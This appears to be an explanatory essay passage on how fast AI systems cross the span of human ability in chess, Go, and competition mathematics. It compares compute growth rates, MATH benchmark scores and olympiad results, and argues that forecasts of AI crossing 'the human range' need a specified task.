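The time a machine takes to cross the human range depends on how fast it improves as well as on how wide the range is. Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings, and a player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to score about 75% against them. A beginner might have a rating of 800 and a world champion 2,800. As a rough rule, each doubling of a computer's speed used to add about 60 points, so crossing those 2,000 points would take about 33 doublings. At one doubling every 18 months, that is about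 50 years, which is close to the actual time, although better programming also helped.

In the 2010s and early 2020s, developers increased the computation used to train leading AI models about fourfold each year, which is two doublings. At that pace, 33 doublings would take less than 17 years. A machine would cross the human range in chess three times as fast, even though the range would be as wide as before. Grace and Alexander can therefore be right that the range is wide in some fields, while Yudkowsky is right that machines may now cross it quickly.

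Researchers have tested people and machines on the same school and competition mathematics problems. When Dan Hendrycks and colleagues introduced the MATH test in 2021, the best model scored 6.9 per cent. On a sample of 20 problems, a computer science doctoral student who did not especially like mathematics scored 40 per cent, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90. Google's Minerva scored 50 per cent on the test in June 2022, and OpenAI's o1 scored about 95 in September 2024.

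A DeepMind system reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024, and systems from OpenAI and DeepMind reached gold in 2025. In July 2026, AFP reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* that two Chinese companies' systems had achieved full marks. Seven of the 666 human contestants also did, according to NDTV. Full marks are the highest possible score, so the results don't show which of the nine was the best mathematician.

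| Field | Range crossed | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to beyond the world champion | 49 years |
| Go | Beginner to beyond the world champion | More than 30 years |
| MATH test | Above the doctoral student to beyond the gold medallist | 2 years |
| Epoch AI's research tasks | Up to the standard expected of staff | Unfinished in November 2026 |

The bottom row is a problem for both sides of the dispute, because both treat intelligence as a single scale. Claude would rank well above Einstein at proving theorems, but somewhere below a competent research assistant at noticing which result matters. People's abilities vary less from one task to another. Someone who can prove a deep theorem can usually also write a sensible summary of it. A predicted date for AI crossing "the human range" therefore means little unless the forecaster specifies the task.
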